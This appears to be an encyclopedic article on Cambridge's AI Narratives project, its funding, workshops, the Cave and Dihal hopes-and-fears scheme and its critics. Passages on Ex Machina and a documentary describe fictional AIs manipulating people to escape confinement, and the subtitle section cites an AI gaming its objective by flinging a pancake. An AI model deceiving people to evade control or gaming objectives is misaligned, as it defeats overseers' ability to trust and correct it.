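# The Cambridge AI Narratives project: how stories shape perceptions of artificial intelligence, and whether studying them changed how AI risk is discussed

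## How the project began and what it set out to show

The AI Narratives project studied how people portray intelligent machines, in fiction and outside it, and what effects those portrayals have. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge ran it in 2017 and 2018 with the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. Their joint report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), covers the English-speaking West, especially the UK. A later phase extended the work to other regions.

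The team borrowed its definition of "narrative" from the literary theorist Mieke Bal, who includes any texts, images, spectacles, events and artefacts that "tell a story". An AI narrative is then any portrayal of a machine to which somebody ascribes intelligence, whether the portrayal calls it a robot, an android or a cyborg. The category includes the golden servants that the god Hephaestus makes in the *Iliad*, the *Terminator* films, newspaper coverage of machine learning, an advertisement for Amazon's Alexa and a scientist's forecast. Accuracy makes no difference, so a careful explanation of how a program learns counts as much as a film about a robot revolt. With a definition this broad, there is little doubt that narratives influence AI, since grant proposals and government papers arguably count too. The claim becomes interesting only when it concerns particular stories and particular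 effects.

### The warnings and the new centre

On 1 May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent (2014). They began with *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film then in cinemas, and warned readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and that creating it would be the biggest event in human history, but that it could also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They argued that AI's impact would depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all. They saw little serious research on these issues outside a few non-profit institutes, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential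 Risk (CSER), which studies dangers that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on CSER's advisory board (Moss, 2014).

The narratives team later quoted this article, though as an example of grand hopes for AI. Their quotation breaks off immediately before the warning.

Other warnings followed. In October 2016, the International Business Times (2016) recalled that Hawking had said AI might spell the end of mankind, and that the entrepreneur Elon Musk had joined him. In December 2015, the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, had granted Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a new centre on the future of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), the executive director of CSER, had helped to develop the proposal there. He announced the grant in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, on the website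 of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works against large-scale risks from technology. The philosopher Huw Price was to direct the centre, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Russell at Berkeley were to lead partner groups. The centre's core work would be the long-term safety of AI, but its remit was broader than CSER's and included nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons.

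Hawking opened the centre on 19 October 2016. In his speech, which the University of Cambridge published in full in *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016), he recalled the appeal for research that he and others had made in 2014 and added, "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!" The narratives project, which would object to the prevalence of fear in stories about AI, therefore developed in an institution that existed at least partly because of a public warning. Some of the researchers' colleagues there were themselves worried about AI risk.

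### The public dialogue and the team

The Royal Society came to the subject through opinion research. In 2016 the Society and the polling company Ipsos MORI ran a public dialogue on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from examples instead of following pre-written rules. The dialogue began with a survey of just under 1,000 people. Only 9% recognised the term "machine learning", although 76% had heard of computers that can recognise speech and answer questions. Members of the public then met researchers in Birmingham, Huddersfield, London and Oxford, for between several hours and two days, to discuss possible uses in health, policing, marketing and other fields. The Society published the results as *Machine learning* in April 2017.

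They had four kinds of concern: that systems might cause harm, as in accidents with driverless cars; that machines might replace people at work, or people might rely on them too much; that services might become less personal; and that individuals might have fewer choices. Opinions varied considerably depending on the application, who was developing it and who would benefit. Craig (2017), in *Machine learning*, the slides for a talk that November, listed some of the questions people ask: who benefits, who carries the risks, who pays and whether it is fair.

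The narratives project grew out of such questions and a parallel study of data governance by the Royal Society and the British Academy. The dialogue is a good reason to study how people talk about AI, but weak evidence that frightening fiction governs what they think. None of the four groups of concerns is about a robot uprising, and participants who had time to think asked about ownership and fairness. However, the organisers had asked about near-term uses, so participants had little occasion to bring up the Terminator.

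Seven people wrote the eventual report, according to the project page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Stephen Cave, the centre's executive director, works on the philosophy and ethics of technology and has served as a British diplomat, according to the biographical note *Dr Stephen Cave*. Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar, led the programme on a year's secondment from Cambridge's Faculty of English. Kanta Dihal was the postdoctoral researcher. *AI Narratives* (2018), a University of Cambridge notice for one of her talks, places her work between science communication, literature and science, and science fiction. Beth Singler held a post at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion, and CRASSH (2018), Cambridge's humanities research centre, introduced her as a social and digital anthropologist. The other three were Claire Craig, the Royal Society's chief science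 policy officer, and two of the society's policy advisers, Jessica Montgomery and Lindsay Taylor. Computer scientists took part in the project mainly as speakers.

### Four workshops and a report

More than 150 people attended the project's four workshops, in Cambridge and London, between May 2017 and May 2018. The first, on 16 May 2017, focused on which stories about intelligent machines are most common and where they come from. Five of its twelve speakers were members of the project team. The others included Elly Truitt, a historian of medieval automata, and Gabriel Recchia, who was using a computer to analyse a collection of over 100,000 film subtitles. He found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. Control also links hope to fear in Cave and Dihal's classification of such stories.

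Two weeks later, on 30 May, the project held a workshop on what nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change could teach people who talk about AI. The eight speakers included the plant scientist David Baulcombe, the fusion physicist Steven Cowley and the climate scientist Tamsin Edwards. The team drew a lesson about hype from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who promised in 1954 that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Critics were still quoting him decades later. The public argument over modified crops came to express wider discontent over globalisation and corporate control. Although the project worried about an excess of fear, some participants thought that fear of nuclear power had done some good, because it pushed the people who built and ran reactors to make safety part of their culture. The team's report included this among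 the lessons for AI. The team acknowledged that all of these case studies rest on the recollections of individuals.

The third workshop, on 13 and 14 July 2017, was part of the centre's first annual conference, at Jesus College. According to the University of Cambridge's notice, the first day, which the Royal Society co-organised, covered how films, literature and the arts had shaped expectations, fears and "even the technology itself". The second day was about trust. The speakers included Russell, Neil Lawrence of Sheffield and Amazon, and Shanahan, who by then worked for Google DeepMind as well as Imperial. Cassian Harrison of BBC4 and Ben Russell of the Science Museum came from outside research. The consultancies Accenture and PwC sponsored the conference.

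For the last workshop, on 3 May 2018, the organisers invited people whose work involves communicating about AI: Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*, Sally Davies of *Aeon* magazine, two BBC staff, the graphic artist Sydney Padua, Tabitha Goldstaub of the AI firm CognitionX, and Gila Sacks from the government department responsible for digital policy. They debated the earlier findings with scholars and scientists, and discussed how academic research might influence public debate and policy. The advice to practitioners at the end of the report draws heavily on this meeting.

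The team then wrote up the discussions, and the Royal Society released the report on 11 December 2018. At least two of its four reviewers had earlier ties to the work. Ghahramani, by then chief scientist at Uber, had been the centre's founding deputy director, and the sociologist Amanda Rees had spoken at the fourth workshop. The team described the report as presenting the "main insights and conclusions" of the workshops, not as a systematic review of the literature in any of the disciplines involved. Its claims that a type of story is prevalent therefore rest mostly on the considered opinion of well-informed people, with examples, and seldom on a count. The team also listed research that still needed doing, including studies of press coverage beyond the *New York Times*, a large survey of how science fiction affects AI researchers, and work on who benefits from the stories in circulation.

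Three observations motivated the project: prevalent stories about AI did not match the science, too many of them were stories of fear, and there was too little diversity among the people who told them and among the people and machines they showed. The report's conclusions include much the same observations, so it is hard to say that the workshops tested them. The participants seem instead to have started with these views and added detail to them.

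### The three claimed effects

Fictional and non-fictional stories together form what the team calls a "narrative ecosystem", and this ecosystem, they hold, influences AI's "research, reception and regulation". The reasoning behind the claim lies scattered over several pages of the report. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Most people know little about the science of AI.
2. They therefore form their expectations from the applications they have used and from the prevalent stories about the future.
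3. Those stories dwell on matters that make up a very small part of AI research, or that are decades if not centuries away.
4. So people expect too much of AI, or fear the wrong things.
5. These mistakes affect whether the public accepts AI, how governments regulate it, and which research attracts money.

Step 3 is a judgement made in 2018, and the pace of AI progress since then has weakened it. The other steps are plausible enough, but steps 2 and 5 are causal claims, and each of the three effects needs its own kind of evidence.

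Reception is the easiest to test. To find out whether a portrayal changes what people believe, researchers could randomly assign people to different portrayals and compare their views afterwards. A survey finding that anxious respondents know the *Terminator* films could not show this, because nearly everybody knows them and anxious people may seek them out. Even after an experiment, researchers would still need to find out whether the change lasts and whether it affects what people do.

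The team describes two ways stories could influence regulation. Policymakers may respond to a story because it resonates with the public, or they may have absorbed it themselves. Only the first route depends on stories having already changed public opinion. Stories could do harm by encouraging false fears, which might lead to rules that stifle a useful industry, or false hopes, which might persuade a government to leave a sector unregulated. A minister can mention killer robots in a speech without the story having affected policy, so researchers would need drafts, minutes and votes in which a story altered a provision, and some reason to think the provision would otherwise have been different.

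The influence of narratives on research is the hardest to establish. According to the report, hype draws money into fashionable fields and away from others. To establish this, one would need funding records showing that the coverage came before the money, and would have to rule out the field's scientific promise as the explanation for both. The team also suspects, based on qualitative work that speakers presented at the third workshop, that science fiction affects who becomes an AI researcher and what they try to build. Researchers can testify to such influence, but a person who likes both robots and novels about robots may have developed each interest independently.

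The partners stated the claim more strongly in some places than in others. In December 2017 Susannah Odell, a policy adviser, wrote on the Royal Society's blog that narratives can affect a technology's development and uptake "in subtle ways". In the report, exaggerated portrayals "may contribute" to misinformed debate, with "potentially significant consequences" for research, funding, regulation and reception. The press release, the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), drops "potentially" and calls the consequences "significant", though the evidence was the same.

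### Who paid

The centre's Leverhulme grant funded Cave, Dihal and Dillon during the project, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported Singler through the Faraday Institute. Cambridge later listed further grants in an impact case study, its own account of what the research had achieved outside academia. The case study is in the public *Impact case study database* for REF 2021, the UK's national research assessment.

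| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Ethics & Society | £175,000 | Global AI Narratives, 2018–2021 |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | £174,954.33 | Global AI Narratives, 2018–2022 |
| Boeing | £92,294.97 | Public perception of autonomous flight, 2019–2020 |
| Economic and Social Research Council (impact fund) | £20,000 | Diversifying AI narratives, 2018 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | £8,500 | AI and gender, 2019 |
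| Cambridge-Africa ALBORADA fund | £5,000 | Workshop on sub-Saharan Africa, 2019 |
| PwC | £3,000 | AI and gender, 2019 |
| Royal Society | £2,013.10 | Grant to Dillon, 2017–2018 |

These grants total about £481,000, of which the three companies gave about £270,000, or 56%. Hardly any of the company money can have affected the 2018 report, because DeepMind's grant began in the month the report was released and Boeing's study came later. The only earlier company money was the sponsorship of the July conference.

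Company funding matters more in judging what the research achieved. Cambridge's case study presents DeepMind and Boeing both as funders and as evidence of impact. It cites a DeepMind briefing paper of September 2018 that took its epigraph from an essay by Cave and Dihal, and a letter in which Boeing praises the study of autonomous flight that it had paid for. A company that has commissioned research has an obvious reason to call it useful, so Boeing's letter is weaker evidence than the same letter from a company that hadn't funded the work. DeepMind's case is less clear, since its briefing paper predates its grant by three months. The company may have liked the work and then decided to support it, or the paper and the grant may both have come from an existing relationship. Both firms also have a commercial interest in how the public feels about autonomous machines. Neither is therefore an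 independent source on the project's influence, though none of this shows that a funder altered a finding.

The centre has outlasted the project. Since November 2023 it has been part of Cambridge's new Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, according to the directory entry *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, is now the Leverhulme centre's executive director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. Cave is its academic director and co-directs the institute. Counted from the launch, the ten-year Leverhulme grant ends in 2026. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page for the centre, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, invites donors and companies to support its research.

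## What the researchers found in three thousand years of stories

*The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018), an essay published in *Nature* five months before the joint report, traces stories of intelligent machines from the *Iliad* to the television series *Westworld*. Cave and Dihal describe how the mood of these stories changed over time. Greek authors mostly imagined useful machines, such as Hephaestus's golden servants and the bronze giant Talos, who guards Crete by throwing boulders at invaders. Western Europeans then lost the art of building automata for about a thousand years. Craftsmen in Byzantium and the Arab world preserved it, and Westerners came to see such machines as foreign and suspect. Legend credited the medieval scholar Roger Bacon with a bronze head that could answer any question, and stories of this kind end with the head being destroyed. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's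 *The Sandman* (1816), a young man falls in love with a woman called Olimpia, discovers that she is an automaton and kills himself.

The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", destroy the people who made them. Cave and Dihal call rebellion the most potent fear about AI. They connect Čapek's version with the factory production, revolution and mechanised war of his time.

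### Four hopes and four fears

The following year, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted "some of the fundamental hopes and fears" into four hopes, each with a parallel fear. The works they cite range from the *Argonautica*, the Greek epic in which Talos appears, to the *Star Wars* film *Solo* (2018). Their non-fiction includes books by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, a PwC report on healthcare, a White House report on AI policy and the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. All the examples in this table come from works they cite.

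| Hope | Paired fear | A story that contains both |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | "Be Right Back", an episode of *Black Mirror* (2013): a bereaved woman buys an artificial copy of her partner and finds it hollow |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947): robots take over so many tasks that people have nothing left to do |
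| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other | *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with his operating system |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against us | *The Terminator* (1984): a military defence network becomes self-aware and attacks humanity |

For a public survey, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's *Scary Robots* (2019) turned these headings into eight claims about AI.

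According to Cave and Dihal, control links each hope to its fear. Dihal's reasoning, given in a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, can be spelled out as follows. People want machines that can take the place of a servant, a soldier, an adviser or a lover. To do that well, a machine must understand what somebody wants, judge unfamiliar situations and act without waiting for orders. A machine with those abilities could also choose to do something else, so the better it fulfils the hope, the less its owner can rely on controlling it. In *Nature* the pair had described the same tension as a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

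The argument fits dominance and uprising very well. A general who wants machines that can win a war without him must also give them the means to defeat him. It fits the other pairs less well. The robots in "With Folded Hands" make people obsolete without rebelling, by thoroughly following their directive to serve people and guard them from harm. Someone who prefers an agreeable artificial companion to his friends may have lost control of his life, but not of the companion. The scheme therefore uses "control" for two different problems: machines escaping their owners, and people ending up worse off because they got what they asked for.

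One could also reject the step from ability to choice. A chess program can beat its programmer without wanting anything other than what he built it to do, if it wants anything at all. The history in *Nature* also fits a little awkwardly with the idea that the fear follows from the hope. If it did, we would expect many rebellious machines in the Greek stories, but by Cave and Dihal's own account those stories mostly express straightforward hopes. The reasoning may explain why a story of rebellion is always possible, but Cave and Dihal turn to industry and war to explain why such stories became so popular in the twentieth century.

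### *Ex Machina* in the scheme

Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2015) is a useful test because Cave and Dihal discuss it, and so does one of their main critics, Isabella Hermann of the Technical University of Berlin. Nathan, the head of a large internet company, brings a young employee, Caleb, to his remote laboratory to judge whether Ava, a robot with a woman's face, has a mind. Ava convinces Caleb that she cares for him, and he helps her escape. She kills Nathan and leaves Caleb locked in the building.

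In *Nature*, Cave and Dihal list Ava among the robots who overthrow their masters, which puts *Ex Machina* under uprising. The film also belongs under gratification, since Nathan designs female robots for his own pleasure and Caleb falls for one of them. The two men never form a real bond with each other, which is close to alienation. The film matches the argument about control almost step by step. Nathan eventually explains that the real test was whether Ava could use imagination, empathy and sexual attraction to make Caleb help her escape. To find out whether he has succeeded, he has to give her a chance to leave, and the abilities he is testing for are the ones she needs to get away.

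Cave and Dihal's scheme helps much less with the question of whose hopes and fears these are. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, reports that critics widely agree that *Ex Machina* begins as a story about men who objectify and confine a woman, but disagree about whether it goes on to criticise this or merely repeats it. A viewer who takes Ava's side will find the ending hopeful, but the scheme covers only what humans want or fear from machines.

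They also barely cover Nathan. He built Ava's mind from data his company, Bluebook, had collected on how people interact, which many viewers might find more worrying than Ava. The scheme treats power over other people as a hope, and pairs it with the fear that the machines will rebel. Everyone except the person with that power would more obviously fear that the machines will obey him.

### Human bodies and extreme outcomes

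In the joint report, the team also described how storytellers give AI a body, usually a human one, and expect either wonders or disaster from it. The Royal Society report gives three explanations for the human shape. Many people, at least in the West, believe that humans are the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings as human too, as they have done with gods, angels and demons. Storytellers also tend to give machines human jobs. C-3PO in *Star Wars*, for example, works as a translator and diplomat and looks like a metal man. Finally, film and television need bodies to show on screen, and the simplest way to bring a machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it.

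If the demands of the screen are the main reason AIs are shown as humanoid, books should have fewer humanoids. The report's list of exceptions is some evidence for this, because all its fictional examples are printed works. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people depend on a system that spans their world. The AI in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* runs on a mainframe computer. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels have the Minds, benevolent AIs that govern a society, and Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* is about software creatures with animal bodies.

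Outside the project, *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) analysed 115 fictional AIs, 93 of them from novels. Only 46, or 40%, fell into the group labelled "human", but nearly all the rest had some kind of body, often that of a vehicle or another machine. Even the AIs that ran networks and buildings scored an average of 0.61 for physical presence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the 115 partly for variety, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of all fictional AIs look human. The best-known examples don't all have human bodies either. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb and colleagues, 2022), experts most often mentioned *The Terminator*, with its humanoid killer, followed by HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

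A human body usually brings a sex and a skin colour with it, and the project went on to study both.

The evidence that stories portray AI in extremes is thinner. The team wrote that popular portrayals in the English-speaking West are either exaggeratedly optimistic or melodramatically pessimistic. They suggested that the grand hopes arise because AI looks like a master technology, one that would amplify the intelligence behind every other human achievement. Neither the joint report nor the abstract of the 2019 paper gives a count of moderate stories to compare with the extreme ones. Osawa and colleagues scored how friendly each AI was to humans, and the averages for their four groups lay between 0.56 and 0.84, so the typical machine in their collection was more friendly than hostile. But nearly half of the works came from Japan, so the collection is only loosely comparable with stories from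 the English-speaking West.

### The book of 2020

Cave, Dihal and Sarah Dillon edited *AI Narratives: A History of Imaginative Thinking about Intelligent Machines*, which Oxford University Press published in 2020. Its sixteen chapters grew out of the workshops. The first seven run from Homer to modernism, and the other nine cover themes such as slavery, cyberpunk and sex robots. The editors argue that stories about intelligent machines matter because they form the background against which engineers develop AI and other people interpret and assess it.

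According to Henrickson (2020), who reviewed the book, power connects the chapters. Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas begin with the self-steering ships in the *Odyssey* and the golden attendants in the *Iliad*. They conclude that the Greeks already thought of intelligent machines as artificial slaves, ranked above tools and below people. Dihal's chapter extends this idea to modern fiction. She argues that stories of AI uprisings repeat much older accounts of intelligent people whom others used as tools, and are not really about technology, certainly not its current state. On this reading, the robots of *R.U.R.* frighten audiences because real slaves have rebelled before and had good reason to.

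Cave writes about mind uploading, the idea that a person could survive death as software. He found that non-fiction authors had done much to win public support for it, using storytelling techniques, while novelists treated it with more nuance and doubt. This complicates the project's complaint about exaggeration, since the exaggeration here came from non-fiction.

Henrickson admired the scholarship but pointed out that the contributors seldom refer to each other's chapters and keep returning to the same examples, such as *Blade Runner*. She wanted more on non-fiction. She also thought that much of the analysis restated the accepted view that fictional machines are superhuman, slaves, or both, and that their value depends on human control. Lawrence-Archer (2020), who was chief operating officer of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, reviewed the book in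 *AI Ethics*. He objected that it concentrates on humanlike AI. In his view, whether a machine is conscious, deserves rights or might take over had little relevance to the narrow systems that companies and governments were then using to sort job applicants or recommend products. His objection was fairer in 2020 than it is today, when a single general-purpose system can carry out long and varied tasks on its own.

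### What the subtitles showed

Gabriel Recchia's chapter comes last and depends less on the literary judgement of the project's leaders than any other part of this research. He expanded the analysis of film subtitles that he had presented at the first workshop, looking for what characterises mentions of AI in English-language films and television. The word "control" was prominent. A count alone would mean little, because any film with a cockpit or a police force is likely to contain the word, but Recchia confirmed that many of the uses expressed a fear that either the humans or the machine would lose control.

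He then compared these fears with how real systems fail. In films, circuits go haywire or robots rebel, but a real system may follow its instructions in a way that nobody intended. One of his examples is an AI that flings a pancake upwards to keep it in the air as long as possible. It has no will of its own and is still obeying its instructions, but its makers haven't got what they wanted. The argument in Dihal's lecture, in which a machine becomes able to choose otherwise, does not cover this case. Recchia thought it a shame that films so rarely showed real failures, partly because they would make good plots. He was less dismissive of stories about an evil overlord with AI at his command, given how companies and states might use it.

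Recchia worked from subtitles, which record speech but not images, so his study cannot show how often films give AI a human body. Word frequencies also cannot show whether a film endorses a fear or makes fun of it. The study supports the claim that control is a recurring theme, but it provides no evidence for or against the claim that hopes and fears come in four pairs.

The team claimed further support from the Royal Society's public dialogue on machine learning, writing that the subtitle analysis "directly reflected" its findings. The match is looser than that, because the participants' worries about lost jobs or impersonal services concern "control" only in a very broad sense of the word.

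### Would other readers find the same four pairs?

A few good examples are enough to show that people have a certain hope or fear, but showing how common it is requires a defensible way of choosing the works. Cave and Dihal's abstract gives the number of works they surveyed, 300, but no rule for selecting them, no totals for each category and no measure of whether two readers would sort them alike. Their article appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as a Perspective, a format that journals use more for argument than for data. Most of the works they cite are in English, and many are famous, which is reasonable for studying influential stories but not for studying what storytellers in general have imagined.

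Two readers might well put the same story under different headings. In *Westworld*, paying visitors do as they like with android hosts, a company profits from them, and the hosts revolt. One reader could file it under gratification and another under uprising, and both would be right. A proper test would give the definitions to people who had no part in devising them and have them sort a random sample of stories separately. They could also answer "several of these" or "none", which would be the most informative answers. Hermann cites a rough division of AI films into two plots, in which a machine with a body tries to become more human, or a computer system tries to rule. The second plot clearly belongs under uprising, but a robot who longs to be human, like the child David in Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, has no obvious place among the eight headings.

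Osawa and colleagues took more of these precautions. They set criteria for the sample in advance with critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction authors. Two experts then scored the AIs on features such as learning, language and human shape. Their agreement reached 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A clustering program grouped the AIs by their scores, and the researchers settled on four groups, none of which corresponds to a hope or a fear: humans, simple machines, "buddies" such as intelligent vehicles, and infrastructure such as Skynet, the network in the *Terminator* films.

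Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, reached results closer to Cave and Dihal's. They found 113 films about robots and AI on the Internet Movie Database and ran 565 pages of plot synopses through a text-analysis program, which produced six classes of vocabulary. From these they derived four representations of AI: an individual machine that helps humanity, an individual machine that opposes it, a system that helps humanity, and a system that opposes it. Helping and opposing correspond roughly to hope and fear, but the second distinction is between a single character and a whole system, and immortality, ease, gratification and dominance do not appear as separate representations.

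These studies don't refute Cave and Dihal, because they addressed different questions. Grouping machines by their shape and abilities is unlikely to reveal what people want from them. The later researchers also had to make choices, about which features to score and where to divide the clusters. Still, one would expect four natural pairs to leave clearer traces in other people's results. The individual hopes and fears are plainly in the stories, but the symmetry, with exactly four of each and a partner for every one, looks more like Cave and Dihal's arrangement than something they found. Their scheme is a good list of questions to ask about a story, but a poor basis for saying which hopes or fears are most widespread.

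### Are the stories about AI at all?

Hermann raised a more basic objection, first in *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), a one-page reply in the journal that had published Cave and Dihal's article, and then at length in 2021. She argues that science fiction consists of human dramas for a human audience. A drama needs characters who want things and can come into conflict, so writers give their machines a will, feelings and often a body. In her reading, the machine may stand for something other than AI. HAL can represent organisations that cannot admit their faults and instead blame human error. In *I, Robot* (2004) the computer VIKI decides to sacrifice some people to save humanity, which Hermann takes as a criticism of utilitarian thinking that disregards individual lives. The discarded robots that a crowd tortures in *A.I.* represent people whom others have treated cruelly.

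If that is right, a researcher who lists *A.I.* among humanity's hopes and fears about technology has misunderstood the film. Hermann objects in particular to Cave and Dihal's statement that stories about intelligent machines should broadly reflect the real state of the technology. She accepts that standard for science communication but not for fiction. She then applies the standard to *Ghost in the Machine* (2019), a documentary by Beth Singler, a member of the project team, which the Leverhulme centre and the Faraday Institute co-produced. Between expert interviews, a child actor plays an AI that tries to trick a researcher into letting it out. Hermann questions what this adds to a film meant to inform people about science.

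The project has a strong reply, some of it in the researchers' own work. They did not read everything literally. Dihal's chapter on slavery interprets the uprising story much as Hermann would, and in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* Dihal calls Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics a storytelling device, since there would be no story if they worked. But she mentions the laws because they had appeared in a 100-page report by the US Navy, so whatever Asimov intended, someone had applied them to a discussion of real machines. A story can mislead people about AI even if its author was writing about something else. Hermann can hardly deny this, because her warning against literal readings assumes that people make them. In a later opinion piece, *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, Hermann (2024) discusses how archetypes from popular culture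 shape the general perception of AI.

Fiction can also be useful without predicting the future. Dillon describes science fiction as a large body of thought experiments about what might happen. In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) used it that way. They interviewed technologists and writers and analyzed almost 100 recent works, looking for near-term policy questions that stories about killer robots tend to obscure.

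Hermann also concludes that the real risks of AI concern surveillance, discrimination and manipulation by companies and governments, not autonomous machines. Her literary argument does not support this conclusion. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, goes further and traces the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival to fiction that people have taken literally. But a film can be a metaphor for slavery and still describe something that might happen. Hermann herself allows that the premise of *Ex Machina*, in which an AI learns from a mass of human social data and then manipulates people, could be a relevant issue. Interpreting the film cannot show whether such a danger is real, because that depends on how AI systems behave.

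Her objection to the demand for realism is stronger. If uprising stories are about slavery, as Dihal argues, nobody should expect them to match the current state of machine learning, and the project's complaint that they don't is much weaker. The researchers could still argue that viewers mistake the metaphor for a forecast and form their opinions of AI accordingly. But that would require evidence about viewers, which sorting 300 works cannot provide.

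## Who appears in the stories, who tells them and what is missing

The project's researchers also objected that few kinds of people tell the prominent stories about AI or appear in them. In the joint report they called this "narrative injustice" and described three forms of it: some groups are less likely to have written the prevalent stories, some are less likely to be the protagonists, and the stories may repeat stereotypes or other biases. These problems can occur separately. A film written by a woman, for example, can still be sexist.

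Most of the examples in the Royal Society report are stereotypes. In *Ex Machina*, Caleb is chosen to judge Ava partly because he will find her attractive. In an advertisement for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, a mother sets up the device to guide the father before she leaves him alone with their child. The team offered a counterexample in Lynn Hershman Leeson's film *Conceiving Ada* (1997), in which the AI researcher is a woman and the AI appears as a dog and a bird. They thought the narrow range harmed both the groups who miss the chance to develop their own visions of AI and the wider public, whose debate is poorer without them.

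### Why the range stays narrow

The team blamed social barriers, money and the demands of plot. Women and people of colour in Western societies find it harder to be heard. They may lack training, funding or an influential platform, which can limit the quality and reach of their stories. Few influential stories seem to be written for these groups, so people in them may take less interest in AI even though it will affect them.

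Films cost so much that studios prefer to repeat what has already sold. The team quoted the director Lana Wachowski, who said that "as nature abhors a vacuum, the system abhors originality". When they wrote, the *Terminator* series was about to reach its sixth film. The same habit can help newcomers, because one unconventional success gives studios a new formula to copy, and services such as Netflix have helped cheap productions reach large audiences. News organisations short of advertising income also favour familiar and sensational material. In Britain, many illustrated stories about AI safety with the Terminator.

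Stories also need conflict. A world in which nothing goes wrong is dull, so dystopias are easier to make engaging. This helps to explain why so many stories about AI are frightening, but not why certain people are missing from them, since anybody can come into conflict with a machine. The team's remedy, a wider range of authors, should change who appears in the stories, and perhaps what the characters fear. But those authors will need conflict too, so there is no particular reason to expect their stories to be calmer or closer to the science.

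### White machines

The project's best-known work on stereotypes is about race. In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) argued that people in the English-speaking West mostly imagine intelligent machines as White. They write "White" for the ethnicity and "white" for the colour, and their argument depends heavily on how often the colour suggests the ethnicity. They borrow the idea of a "White racial frame" from the sociologist Joe Feagin, who uses the term for the stereotypes, images and emotions that sustain a ranking of races. Designers and storytellers racialise a machine when they give it features that people use to tell races apart, which may include an accent as well as a face.

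The argument begins with evidence that people see race in machines. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues coloured pictures of Nao, a small humanoid robot, to match the skin of White and Black people in stock photographs, and asked participants to state the robot's race. Between 53% and 70% named the race of the person whose skin colour had been used, and only 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". In a video game that required players to shoot only armed targets, players showed a similar bias against Black men and robots coloured as Black. Another team analysed online comments on videos of three female androids and found over twice as many dehumanising comments about the Black and East Asian ones as about the White one.

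Cave and Dihal then try to show that most intelligent machines are White. They start with real robots. Nao and Pepper have white casings, and Sophia, the talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017, has a White face. To discuss voices, they retell a story from Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* about a former Apple employee. While working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English for Siri, he asked his boss about African American English. His boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market".

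For "The Whiteness of AI", Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal searched Google for stock images in April 2020, using an anonymous browser so that their own search histories would not affect the results. Most of the top pictures for "artificial intelligence" were too abstract to suggest a race, but two showed White human hands and two showed white humanoid robots. A search for "artificial intelligence robot" produced many more white machines. In films, White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop, Ava and the replicants of *Blade Runner*. White actors also voice HAL and the operating system in *Her*. The only Hispanic robot they name is Bender in the cartoon *Futurama*, who also has a White voice actor.

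The film examples are persuasive, although Cave and Dihal chose them instead of drawing a sample. The evidence on real robots is weaker. Bartneck's participants saw a robot in human skin tones, so their answers do not show that people see a white plastic robot as White. Cave and Dihal also quote two other researchers, Riek and Howard, who describe the vast majority of androids as "Asian or Caucasian in their features", which is rather different from describing them as White.

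The simplest explanation for why the machines are White is that White designers and film-makers treat their own appearance as the default without noticing. Cave and Dihal think this is only part of the explanation. If Whiteness were just a default, one would expect aliens to be White too, but the same industries have often given them the features of other races. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian caricature, and critics have called Jar Jar Binks in *Star Wars* a West Indian one.

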